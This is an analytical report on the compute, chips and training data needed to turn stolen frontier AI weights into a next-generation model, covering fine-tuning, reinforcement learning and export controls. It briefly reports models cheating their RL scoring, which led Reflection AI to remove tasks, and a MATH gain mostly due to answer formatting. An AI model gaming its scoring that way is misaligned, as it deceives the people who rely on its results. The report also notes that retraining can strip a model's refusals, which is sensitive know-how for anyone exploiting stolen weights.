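# The compute needed to build a next-generation model from stolen AI weights

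## What stolen weights contain and how further training is measured

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A large language model may have hundreds of billions of them or more. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies how the numbers are used in calculations, they are enough to run the model and train it further. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, spend very large sums on computing to train them. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights gets the result of that training without paying for it. This worries governments as well as companies, since a state that cannot buy enough advanced chips for a large training run could still run, and perhaps improve, a stolen model.

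Stealing a model saves only what was already spent on developing it. Frontier models become outdated quickly, and a thief who wants something better than a copy needs chips, electricity and time for further training, as any other developer would. The amount of training needed to turn a stolen model into a next-generation one can partly be calculated.

### Inside the file, and outside it

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* is Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the director of the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND. Nevo describes weights as the culmination of several costly inputs: compute, an enormous body of training data, and accumulated improvements in training algorithms. His examples are about $78 million of compute for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. These figures are old, and budgets have since grown, which strengthens his point. He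 calls the other things a thief needs to run the model "fairly small potatoes".

A model's weights mostly reveal its architecture. Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post self-described as hastily written, that a weights file reveals the architecture "but not much else". Nevo says more cautiously that one cannot always infer the exact architecture from the weights. The difference is small in practice. The sizes of the stored blocks of numbers show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. They do not show settings that aren't stored as learned numbers, such as how many specialist sub-networks the model uses for each piece of text. A configuration file stored with the weights usually lists these settings. Without it, the thief can try plausible values and keep the ones that make the model predict text well.

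The weights also contain the model's knowledge and behaviour. Nobody can look up the knowledge directly, as in a database, but the thief can ask the model as many questions as the available chips can answer. The behaviour includes following instructions, using tools and working through problems step by step. The thief gets all of this at once by copying the weights, because none of it is stored anywhere else.

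A good deal stays behind on the developer's machines:

- the training data, including the choices about what to filter out and how much of each source to use;
- the reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are tasks packaged with the tools and the automatic scoring that this kind of training needs;
- the training code, which keeps thousands of chips working on one model;
- the optimizer state, the running record that the training algorithm keeps for each weight;
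- earlier checkpoints, the saved copies of the model from before its final stages;
- the results of the developer's experiments, failed ones included.

The optimizer state is the least important of these losses. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages per weight, which together take up more space than the weights, but it rebuilds them early in any new run, so the thief loses little beyond some stability at the restart. Earlier checkpoints matter more, because developers normally reduce the size of the training steps towards the end of pre-training and then train the model to act as an assistant. A thief who has only the finished model must resume training from a point the developer never meant as a starting point. The thief also has to find or build data, environments and code, which depends more on engineers than on chips.

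The experimental results are harder to price, though there is now some evidence of what they cost to produce. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, compared three companies' compute budgets with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. For every dollar spent on final runs, the companies therefore spent roughly three to nine dollars on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These estimates have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than operations performed, and because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger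 share of the operations.

The stolen weights embody the choices that the developer's experiments settled, so the thief can have the present model without repeating those experiments. Denain and Wu similarly observe that if most of the spending is exploration, any competitor that learns what works can reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. But the weights show little about why the developer chose one method over another, and they don't show which methods will work at the next scale. A successor needs new choices, and the thief may have to run some of the experiments behind them.

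The thief is better off than the list suggests, for two reasons. First, the thief may also get the developer's secrets. Banerjee notes that if a developer trained a model on its own internal documents, the weights may contain trade secrets that an attacker could extract by prompting. He also thinks that an intruder able to take the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too. Second, the stolen model can write training code, build tasks and generate example answers, which is why Banerjee sees the most value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. The calculations below assume that the thief gets the weights and the means to run them, but no documents.

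### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to raise it. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, though it does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

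Continued pre-training applies the same next-token training to a model that has already been pre-trained, usually with newer or better data. Developers use it to train the model on specialised text, such as computer code, or to adapt it to longer documents. It differs from initial pre-training in its starting point and, usually, in the number of tokens.

All training after pre-training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers written by people or other models and learns to respond in the same way. The examples usually contain far less text than pre-training used. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and it may run to many thousands of tokens for a task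 such as repairing a large program. Because the model has to generate this training text itself, the computing is quite different from pre-training.

### Counting the compute

Compute here means the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of two numbers. For pre-training there is a simple rule.

*Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens*

Parameters is another word for weights. The rule counts only the active ones, those that the model uses for each token, because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per active weight per token. In the forward pass, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the algorithm calculates how the error depends on each weight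 and on each intermediate result. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP. The rule is approximate because it leaves out the part of the attention mechanism (the comparison of each token with earlier ones) that grows with the length of the text. Running a model takes only the forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active weight per token, a third of what training on the same token takes.

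Turning FLOP into time requires the speed of the chips, and the speed on the specification sheet is never the one achieved in training. Chips wait for numbers to arrive from memory and from other chips, and some of them fail. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into useful operations. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and less for reinforcement learning. With utilization in hand, the amount of hardware time follows:

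*Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)*

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a thousand chip-hours can be a thousand chips running for an hour or one chip running for about six weeks. In practice, a training run also needs enough chips to hold the model, with fast enough links between them. Multiplying chip-hours by a rental price gives the cost. Denain and Wu use a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

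### A reference case

In a hypothetical theft, the stolen model has 300 billion active parameters, and its developer pre-trained it on 56 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 300 billion × 56 trillion, or about 10²⁶ FLOP, for pre-training. The thief owns 20,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

| Quantity | Reference case |
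|---|---|
| Active parameters | 300 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 56 trillion |
| Pre-training compute | about 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Thief's cluster | 20,000 H100-class chips |
| Utilization in pre-training | 30% |
| Time to repeat the pre-training | about 195 days |
| Chip-hours to repeat it | about 94 million |

At the rental prices above, 94 million chip-hours cost between $140 million and $280 million. This covers one pre-training run that succeeds on the first attempt, excluding the experiments before it and the post-training after it, and is the cost that stealing the weights most clearly avoids. Based on the table, each 1% of the original pre-training compute takes about two days on this cluster at 30% utilization.

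The assumed 30% utilization is near the top of the range that Denain and Wu use, and a team without the developer's training code might do worse. The same run would take 390 days at 15% utilization and 167 days at 35%. Lower-precision arithmetic could shorten it. For a model trained in an 8-bit format, Denain and Wu assume peak throughput about one and a half times as high, which would cut the 195 days to about 127 if utilization stayed the same. These assumptions alone could make the 195-day estimate wrong by a factor of two.

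### What counts as the next generation

Developers choose their own version numbers, so a new name doesn't show how much better a model is. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale for comparing models over time. Each model needs scores on at least four benchmarks from a pool of more than three dozen, according to Epoch AI. The scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful, according to Globaia, a site that charts the data.

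According to Epoch AI's latest trend, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gain of about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from 8 before. A next-generation model can therefore be defined as one that scores about 14 points above the stolen model, a year of progress at the frontier, through gains across many kinds of task. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months later.

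The second half of the definition matters because an overall score can hide uneven performance across subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but software engineering scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. A thief who trained a stolen model heavily on one subject could produce a similar imbalance, with an overall score that overstates the model's ability in other subjects.

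Small differences on the index should not count for much. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in, so GPT-5.6 Sol appears at 161.1 in the trend data and at 162 in Lee's comparison. A gap of 14 points is much larger than this variation. The index does not show whether the extra points amount to useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own offices, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

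Improvement from further training is measured from the stolen model, not from whatever the developer has released since. The difference matters because, on the present trend, the frontier would advance another seven or eight points during the 195 days of a full pre-training run.

### Chips, and the ways to extend a model

Chip export controls cannot recover stolen weights, but they can limit how many chip-hours a thief has for training them further and how well the chips work together. The United States requires licences to export AI chips above certain performance levels to China and some other countries, and it restricts sales of the equipment used to make them. The thresholds and exceptions have changed several times. Under the first version of the controls, Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links between chips. The government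 then tightened the rules to cover the H800 as well.

How much that limit constrains the thief depends on what the thief wants to do. The smallest project is to adapt the model with supervised fine-tuning or a short run of reinforcement learning, which leaves most of it unchanged. Large-scale reinforcement learning aims to improve the model's abilities more broadly, and most of its compute goes to generating and scoring rollouts. The thief can also resume next-token training, with or without adding parameters first. The most ambitious option is to train a new model from scratch using distillation, in which the new model learns from the stolen model's outputs.

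## Adapting stolen weights on a small training budget

The way to change a stolen model with the least compute is supervised fine-tuning, perhaps on example questions and answers in a specialist subject or another language. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, except that it normally corrects only errors on the answer, not on the question.

Each token therefore takes as much compute as in pre-training, and fine-tuning takes little compute only because it needs so few tokens. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft taught its 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 to reason at length by fine-tuning it on 16 billion tokens, drawn from 1.4 million questions with worked answers. Phi-4's pre-training had taken about 10 trillion tokens, according to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), so the fine-tuning added about 0.16% to the compute.

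### Training a small part of the model

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the chips must store each weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. Together these commonly take about 16 bytes per weight. If the reference model had 2 trillion weights, active and inactive, they would fill 32 terabytes, or the memory of 400 H100s, not counting intermediate results.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less memory because it leaves the original weights alone. For a block of weights W₀ with d rows and k columns, it learns a correction that is the product of two thin blocks, B and A. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula:

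*Adapted block = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A*

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed setting for the strength of the correction. Training changes only B and A, which contain r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a block with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns and a rank r of 64, that is about 2.1 million numbers instead of 268 million. After training, the thief can add the correction to the original weights, and the model runs as fast as before.

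The savings in memory and computing are smaller than the 128-fold drop in trained numbers suggests. The original weights must still fit in memory, at 2 bytes each in 16-bit form, so the 2-trillion-weight model needs about 50 H100s plus some room for the adapters and intermediate results. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) cites a case in which training up to 10,000 times fewer numbers still took a third of the usual memory. LoRA skips calculating how the error depends on each original weight but does the rest of the usual computing, so it needs about 4 of the usual 6 FLOP. The memory saving is enough to let hobbyists adapt small models. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), individual users can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

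Researchers disagree about how much quality LoRA loses compared with full fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* describes LoRA's results as comparable to those of full fine-tuning across various tasks. *LLiMba* (2026), which covers adapting a small model to Sardinian on a single chip, cites an earlier finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning only at ranks of 256 or more. A thief with a few hundred chips could avoid any such loss by updating all the weights.

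### What published projects cost

The most detailed recent accounts come from the Indian company Gnani.AI. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports the chip-hours for each stage of adapting an open model to eight Indian languages. The company started from the base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 31.6 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Like someone with stolen weights, the company had another developer's finished model and needed compute only for the training it added.

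They used H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. The last column of the table is their chip-hours multiplied by 91, the ratio of the reference model's active parameters to theirs, and divided by the thief's 20,000 chips.

| Stage | H200-hours | Share | Same work on the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 35,112 | 66% | 6.7 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17,205 | 32% | 3.3 days |
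| Reinforcement learning | 763 | 1.4% | 3.5 hours |
| Vocabulary warm-up and compression | 147 | 0.3% | 40 minutes |
| **Total** | **53,227** | **100%** | **about 10 days** |

At its actual size, the whole project would occupy the thief's cluster for 2.7 hours. The 256 chips that Gnani used for its main stages could do the work in about nine days, at a cost of $80,000 to $160,000 at the rental prices used earlier. The ten days in the last column are a better estimate of how long the same programme would take on a stolen frontier model. This scaling is crude because a larger model spends more time passing data between chips, but ten days is still only about 5% of the time needed to repeat the reference model's pre-training. Most of the ten days goes to continued pre-training on 1.27 trillion tokens, which a thief who didn't want to add new languages could skip.

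The ledger covers only the runs that led to the released model. Raj and colleagues exclude tests, retries, discarded runs, experiments with the data mixture, and the compute needed to translate training examples. One excluded experiment trained on 120 billion tokens. At the speed they report for that kind of training, it would have taken about 3,100 chip-hours, four times as many as the released model's reinforcement learning.

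Two smaller projects show how much more compute a whole project can use than a single run. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports 67 chip-days, of which the main experiments took about 40. For *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), one fine-tuning run with its evaluation took between a few hours and four days, but the project needed two to three months of computing. If the omitted work raised the compute for Gnani's project tenfold, the project would still take the thief's cluster little more than a day. On the reference model, the same multiplier would raise the time from ten days to a hundred, although a careful team would run most of its trials on smaller models.

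People often understate the compute used by two projects from 2025, because the published figures cover only reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft made from Phi-4, took under 10²⁰ FLOP. This covers a final run of 90 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 64 problems, and assumes about 10,000 tokens per attempt. The supervised fine-tuning before it took about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP by the rule for training compute, more than thirty times as much. The thief's cluster could do both in a few minutes.

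NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra was a much larger project. Its reinforcement learning took 140,000 H100-hours, or about 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI estimates is under 1% of the compute used to pre-train its starting model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The thief's cluster could supply those H100-hours in seven hours. But NVIDIA had already shrunk the model from 405 to 253 billion parameters and, according to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), trained the smaller version on another 153 billion tokens to restore its quality. By the same rule, that extra training took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the reinforcement learning. A thief who kept the model at its original size would not need it.

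### What a small budget buys

Small training runs are good at changing how a model behaves, such as teaching it a house style, a file format or the use of a particular set of tools. Someone who can retrain the weights can also remove the developer's built-in refusals. The thief can start from the finished assistant and does not need an earlier checkpoint. Abdin and colleagues tried both the finished Phi-4 and a version from before its post-training as starting points, and the two did about equally well on reasoning tests.

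Teaching a model new languages takes more training and weakens some of its other abilities. After continued pre-training, Gnani's model rose from 40.6% to 53.2% on MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages, but its average on nine English tests fell from 70.6% to 68.0%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge in English, fell from 64.8% to 54.8%. The released model scored 5.2 points higher than its starting checkpoint on a combined measure of Indian-language ability and 1.7 points lower in English.

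Some of the most impressive gains come from abilities that the model already had. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, Gnani's model went from 48.7 to 84.8% on MATH, a large set of mathematics problems. The gain took 763 chip-hours, and Raj and colleagues attribute between 81 and 94% of it, depending on how they divide up the responses, to the model more often putting its final answer in the marked box where the test's grader looks for it. The model boxed 2,911 of 5,000 answers before the reinforcement learning and 4,612 after it, while accuracy on the boxed answers rose only from 86.4 to 92.2%. On AIME 2025, a competition where the model already did well, the score went from 72.9 to 74.4%.

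The same reinforcement learning raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 38.2 to 65.0%, but Raj and colleagues publish no similar breakdown of that gain. The run also had a harmful side effect on one reading test in Indian languages, where the share of questions that the model answered in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7% because the scoring did not reward answering in the right language.

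Phi-4-reasoning is better evidence that a small budget can improve a model broadly. Microsoft trained it mainly on mathematics, programming and safety, yet it improved by 30 to 60 percentage points on planning and route-finding problems that the training had not targeted. Abdin and colleagues found that the model learned the format of a reasoned answer almost immediately, while its accuracy kept rising throughout training. They conclude that it learned to reason rather than just copy the format.

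The worked answers, however, came from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The table compares Phi-4 before and after supervised fine-tuning with this teacher.

| Test | Phi-4 | After fine-tuning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62.3 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| Questions on long texts (FlenQA) | 82.0 | 97.7 | 96.8 |
| Programming (HumanEvalPlus) | 83.5 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 71.5 | 74.3 | 79.4 |
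| Microsoft's internal tests (PhiBench) | 58.2 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Recall of books from memory (Kitab) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

The model's score moved towards the teacher's on every row, including the last, where the teacher was worse. On long texts it slightly passed the teacher's. Academic knowledge improved little and recall from memory declined, as one would expect if training on 16 billion tokens of worked problems teaches a model how to approach problems but few new facts.

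Llama-Nemotron Ultra was built in a similar way from Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond. Supervised fine-tuning, partly on answers from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, raised the score to 66.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 76.0%. NVIDIA describes the reinforcement learning as crucial for surpassing DeepSeek-R1. In April 2025, Llama-Nemotron Ultra led all open models on an index that combined seven tests, so the improvement extended beyond GPQA Diamond.

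A thief with a frontier model from 2026 cannot expect to repeat these gains. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 had not had extended reasoning training, and the developers who adapted them could train them on answers from better reasoning models. The stolen model has already had that training, and it may be as good as any teacher the thief can find. None of these projects started with a frontier reasoning model, so none shows that a small budget could raise one by 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gain that defines a next-generation model here. A thief who stole an older model, or who could collect answers from a newer one, would have better prospects.

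### Whether chip limits could stop it

Fine-tuning the reference model on as many tokens as Phi-4-reasoning used would take 6 × 300 billion × 16 billion, or about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP. At 30% utilization, that is 27,000 chip-hours, or about 80 minutes on the thief's cluster. A thief with only 512 H100s could do it in a little over two days, or twice that at 15% utilization. With LoRA, a hundred chips could do it in about a week.

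No realistic chip restriction could prevent this. The hundred chips are only about twice as many as the thief needs to hold the model in memory and run it, so a limit tight enough to stop fine-tuning would nearly have to stop use of the model too. Limiting each chip's speed would not help much either. At a seventh of the H100's speed, the run would take seven weeks instead of one, which would hardly stop a government. The thief could also rent the chips, which would cost $40,000 to $80,000 for the full fine-tuning run.

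A restriction can limit how many training runs a thief attempts. The first run rarely gives the best result, and Abdin and colleagues needed many trials to settle the learning rate, the mixture of data and the choice of teacher. A thief with a hundred chips could complete about seven full-length runs in seven weeks, while one with 20,000 could complete them in a working day.

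## The compute and hardware that reinforcement learning needs

Reinforcement learning can use far more compute than the small projects above did. Gnani's run took 763 chip-hours. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run on about 10,500 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or up to seven million chip-hours. Most of those chips were generating text at any given moment, which is why RL needs different hardware from pre-training.

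### One training step

A step of RL goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks, such as bug reports with copies of the software they concern.
2. The model attempts each task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The rollouts for one task form a group.
3. A program scores each rollout, for instance by running tests on the repaired software, or another model acts as judge.
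4. The algorithm compares each rollout's score with the scores of the others in its group.
5. The training chips adjust the weights accordingly.
6. The new weights go to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next step begins.

Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for the comparison in the fourth item. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) gives it in this form for its model DeepSeek-V3.2:

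*Advantage of a rollout = its score − the average score of its group*

Suppose the model attempts a task 16 times and succeeds four times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

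Every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage. For each token, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. It limits how far this ratio can push an update, so that one batch doesn't change the model too much. Some versions also divide the advantage by the spread of scores within the group. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model from the company behind the Cursor code editor, rejects this step because it magnifies trivial differences when all the rollouts in a group are equally correct.

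### What a token costs

Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate and another 6 to train on. With N for the number of active parameters, the cost is:

*RL compute ≈ (2N + 6N) × tokens = 8N × tokens*

For the reference model, this comes to 2.4 trillion FLOP per token. So 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the original pre-training compute, is enough for about 4.2 trillion tokens. At 50,000 tokens per rollout, that is 83 million rollouts, or 5.2 million groups of 16.

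The rule leaves out several uses of compute. If the thief discards half the rollouts before training, two tokens must be generated for each one used in training, and the total rises from 8N to 10N per training token. The budget is then enough to train the model on 3.3 trillion tokens. A judge model as large as the stolen one would add 2N for each token it reads, although it need not read everything. On software tasks, Reflection AI used a judge only for rollouts that had passed the automatic tests, and gave it only the final change to the program.

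Tasks with many turns take more compute because the model must also process what its tools return, such as error messages and file contents. The 8N rule covers this text if the 50,000 tokens include it, but the model may have to process the same text more than once. When the weights change during a rollout, Reflection AI's system recalculates the earlier context with the new weights at the start of the next turn. For much of the run, the model processed more tokens of new input than it generated, even though the system reused stored results for over 94% of the input. Each time the model reprocesses a token, it adds another 2N of compute.

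Beam's training campaign produced over 100 million rollouts, more than the 83 million in the reference calculation, but Beam has only 23.4 billion active parameters. Each token takes about thirteen times as much compute with the reference model. If the rollouts were the same length, repeating the campaign on the stolen model would take Reflection AI's cluster about a year instead of four weeks.

### When tasks run out before chips

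The thief would need 5.2 million tasks to use the full budget of 10²⁵ FLOP if each task is used once. This number depends on the group size. *Prorsa* (2026), a paper on scheduling RL across chips, uses groups of 8 for mathematics and 32 for agentic tasks, which would require 10.4 million and 2.6 million tasks respectively.

Published collections are smaller than this. To train DeepSeek-V3.2 as an agent, DeepSeek generated 85,000 prompts in about 1,800 environments. A thief with the same collection would have to train on each prompt about 61 times to use up the budget. Cursor, by contrast, never trained on the same prompt twice. Reflection AI gathered several million tasks from public sources, vendors and its own software, but kept about one million. Its main training jobs ran more than 80 million rollouts, or roughly 80 per task.

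It discarded so many because a task is useful only if its scoring is reliable and the model succeeds on some attempts but not all. A frontier model already solves many public tasks every time, so the thief needs harder ones than most developers do. Unreliable scoring is harmful because the model learns whatever raises the score, including cheating. Reflection AI's pool of tasks shrank during its experiments because it removed tasks as the model found new ways to cheat on them.

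Vendors sell good tasks at high prices, and a thief might struggle to buy millions of them discreetly. The thief could instead have models build them. In Reflection AI's method for software tasks, an agent takes a real change from a public repository, restores the program to its state before the change, and writes tests for the missing behaviour. The tests must fail on the old version and pass on the new one. Other models then look for unclear instructions and for wrong solutions that would pass the tests. A stolen frontier model could probably do this work well, but the work would take chips away from training.

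The thief can also run more rollouts on each task. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 H200-hours to find the best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts among tasks and training steps. The best number per task rose with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, raising it from 512 to as many as 2,048 brought no improvement. At 512 rollouts per task, 10²⁵ FLOP would cover only about 163,000 tasks, which is much closer to the number developers have. But the levelling-off came earlier on hard problems, and the experiments used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a few thousand mathematics problems. Extra compute can make up for a shortage of tasks only to a point, and nobody has published where that point lies for a frontier model.

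### Why utilization is low

Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilization for RL and 15 to 35% for pre-training, because generation uses chips less efficiently than training does. Their appendix uses a lower range for RL, 1 to 10%. The choice of range greatly affects how long the thief's 20,000 chips would take.

| Utilization | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 117 days | 1,170 days |
| 10% | 58 days | 585 days |
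| 20% | 29 days | 293 days |

At 10%, the smaller run takes 28 million chip-hours and costs $42 million to $84 million at the rental prices used earlier. The larger run uses as much compute as the original pre-training but takes three times as long. At 1%, even the smaller run would last 585 days.

Generation is inefficient because the model produces one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory for each token. An H100-class chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, or 1.7 trillion weights in 16-bit form. With a single rollout, the chip performs only 2 FLOP per weight it reads, so it achieves about 3.35 trillion FLOP per second, or 0.3% of its peak.

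Chips can get closer to their peak speed by working on many rollouts at once, because the rollouts then share each reading of the weights. A simple model that uses all its weights for every token would need about 300 simultaneous rollouts to reach that peak. The reference model, if it has 2 trillion weights in total, would need around 2,000, because each token uses only 15% of the weights while a large batch uses nearly all of them.

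Memory usually prevents batches of that size. For every rollout, the chips store a key-value cache of intermediate results from all the earlier tokens and read it again for each new token. Rollouts on different tasks can't share this cache. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* that the short rollouts finish first, leaving a small batch of long ones with large caches, and the number of tokens generated per second falls.

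Chips can also sit idle. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800s, *RollPacker* (2025) found that generation took about 70% of each training step. The chips' processors were up to 80% busy at the start, but those that finished early then sat idle until the longest response in the batch was complete. Tasks that use tools bring other delays. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks. An average step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, training 23% and starting the software environments 15%. The average rose to 513 seconds when environments failed to start properly, which happened about once in ten steps in the company's production runs.

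Developers avoid much of the waiting by running generation and training at the same time on separate chips. This is called asynchronous RL. The thief then has to decide how many chips to give each job. If training runs at 30% utilization, as in the pre-training estimate, then 10% overall implies that generation runs at only about 3.3%:

*8 ÷ 10% = (6 ÷ 30%) + (2 ÷ 3.3%)*

Generation uses a quarter of the FLOP but three-quarters of the chip time, so the thief would assign about 15,000 chips to generation and 5,000 to training. *RollPacker* measured a similar share for generation, 70%. Reflection AI gave generation a larger share, with up to 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for training.

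Lower-precision numbers help because the chips have fewer bytes to read. At a fixed speed per user, an 8-bit version of Beam produced about 1.6 times as many tokens per chip as the 16-bit version, and a 4-bit version produced six times as many. The H100 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so the thief could expect a gain closer to that of the 8-bit version.

### Generating in one place and training in another

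Each training chip calculates updates from its own share of the rollouts, and the chips must combine these updates at every step. They also need memory for the gradients and optimizer state. This work needs fast chips with fast links between them, either in one place or very well connected.

The generating chips need to communicate with each other much less. Each group of chips that holds one copy of the model must have fast internal links. For the reference model in 16-bit form, that group is at least 50 H100s. Separate copies don't have to communicate with each other. They receive tasks and send back rollouts, which are small. Gao and colleagues put a single exchange between model and environment at a few kilobytes to a few megabytes.

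The new weights are the exception. Gao and colleagues needed 30 seconds to send the 61 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter model over a 200-gigabit Ethernet network. At that rate, sending the reference model's 4 terabytes would take more than half an hour. In *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), updating the weights took 13.5% of the time when training and generation ran on different kinds of machine with a slow connection, but 1.9% when all the chips were H800s.

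Cursor dealt with this by sending only the changes to the weights. Its model Composer 2 is built on the open model Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. Each training machine kept a copy of the weights it had last sent, calculated the difference after each step, compressed it and uploaded it to ordinary cloud storage. Training updated the whole model, but each step of RL changed the weights so little that the compressed difference was a "handful of gigabytes". Generating clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the differences and rebuilt the new weights themselves, so they needed no direct connection to the training cluster.

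The reference model has about twice as many weights, so its changes might total 10 gigabytes per step. A one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could carry that in 80 seconds. The thief could therefore spread the 15,000 generating chips over several data centres, as long as each site can hold at least one copy of the model.

Some of these chips could also do other work. Cursor used a separate company, Fireworks AI, to run its generation, and *ROSE* (2026) ran rollouts on chips borrowed from a cluster that was serving models to users. A government already running the stolen model for its own staff could use those chips for rollouts when demand is low. The software environments run mostly on ordinary processors. Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines in each cluster, which takes considerable engineering but no advanced AI chips.

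### Whether inference chips are good enough

Because generation depends so heavily on memory, chips with little computing power but fast memory might be well suited to RL. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, is the obvious example. The table combines specifications from Gao and colleagues and from Li and colleagues. The last column shows how much arithmetic each chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Chips with low values suit generation better than training.

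| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 37 |
| A910X | 313 | 64 GB | 1.94 TB/s | 162 |
| BI-V150 | 96 | 32 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 120 |

Yan and colleagues compared the H20 and the H800 using mathematics problems and models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At rental prices of $1.85 an hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens per dollar, while the H800 trained on 3.12 times as many. Output per chip matters more to a thief who can't buy chips freely. By these figures, one H20 generated about 95% as many tokens per hour as one H800, but trained at only a ninth of its speed.

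At these ratios, about 15,700 H20s could replace the 15,000 generating chips in the reference case. With 5,000 H100s for training, the run would still take 58 days. A thief with only 20,000 H20s would need about 176 days, three times as long as with H100s. The H20's lower peak speed alone would make pre-training take nearly seven times as long.

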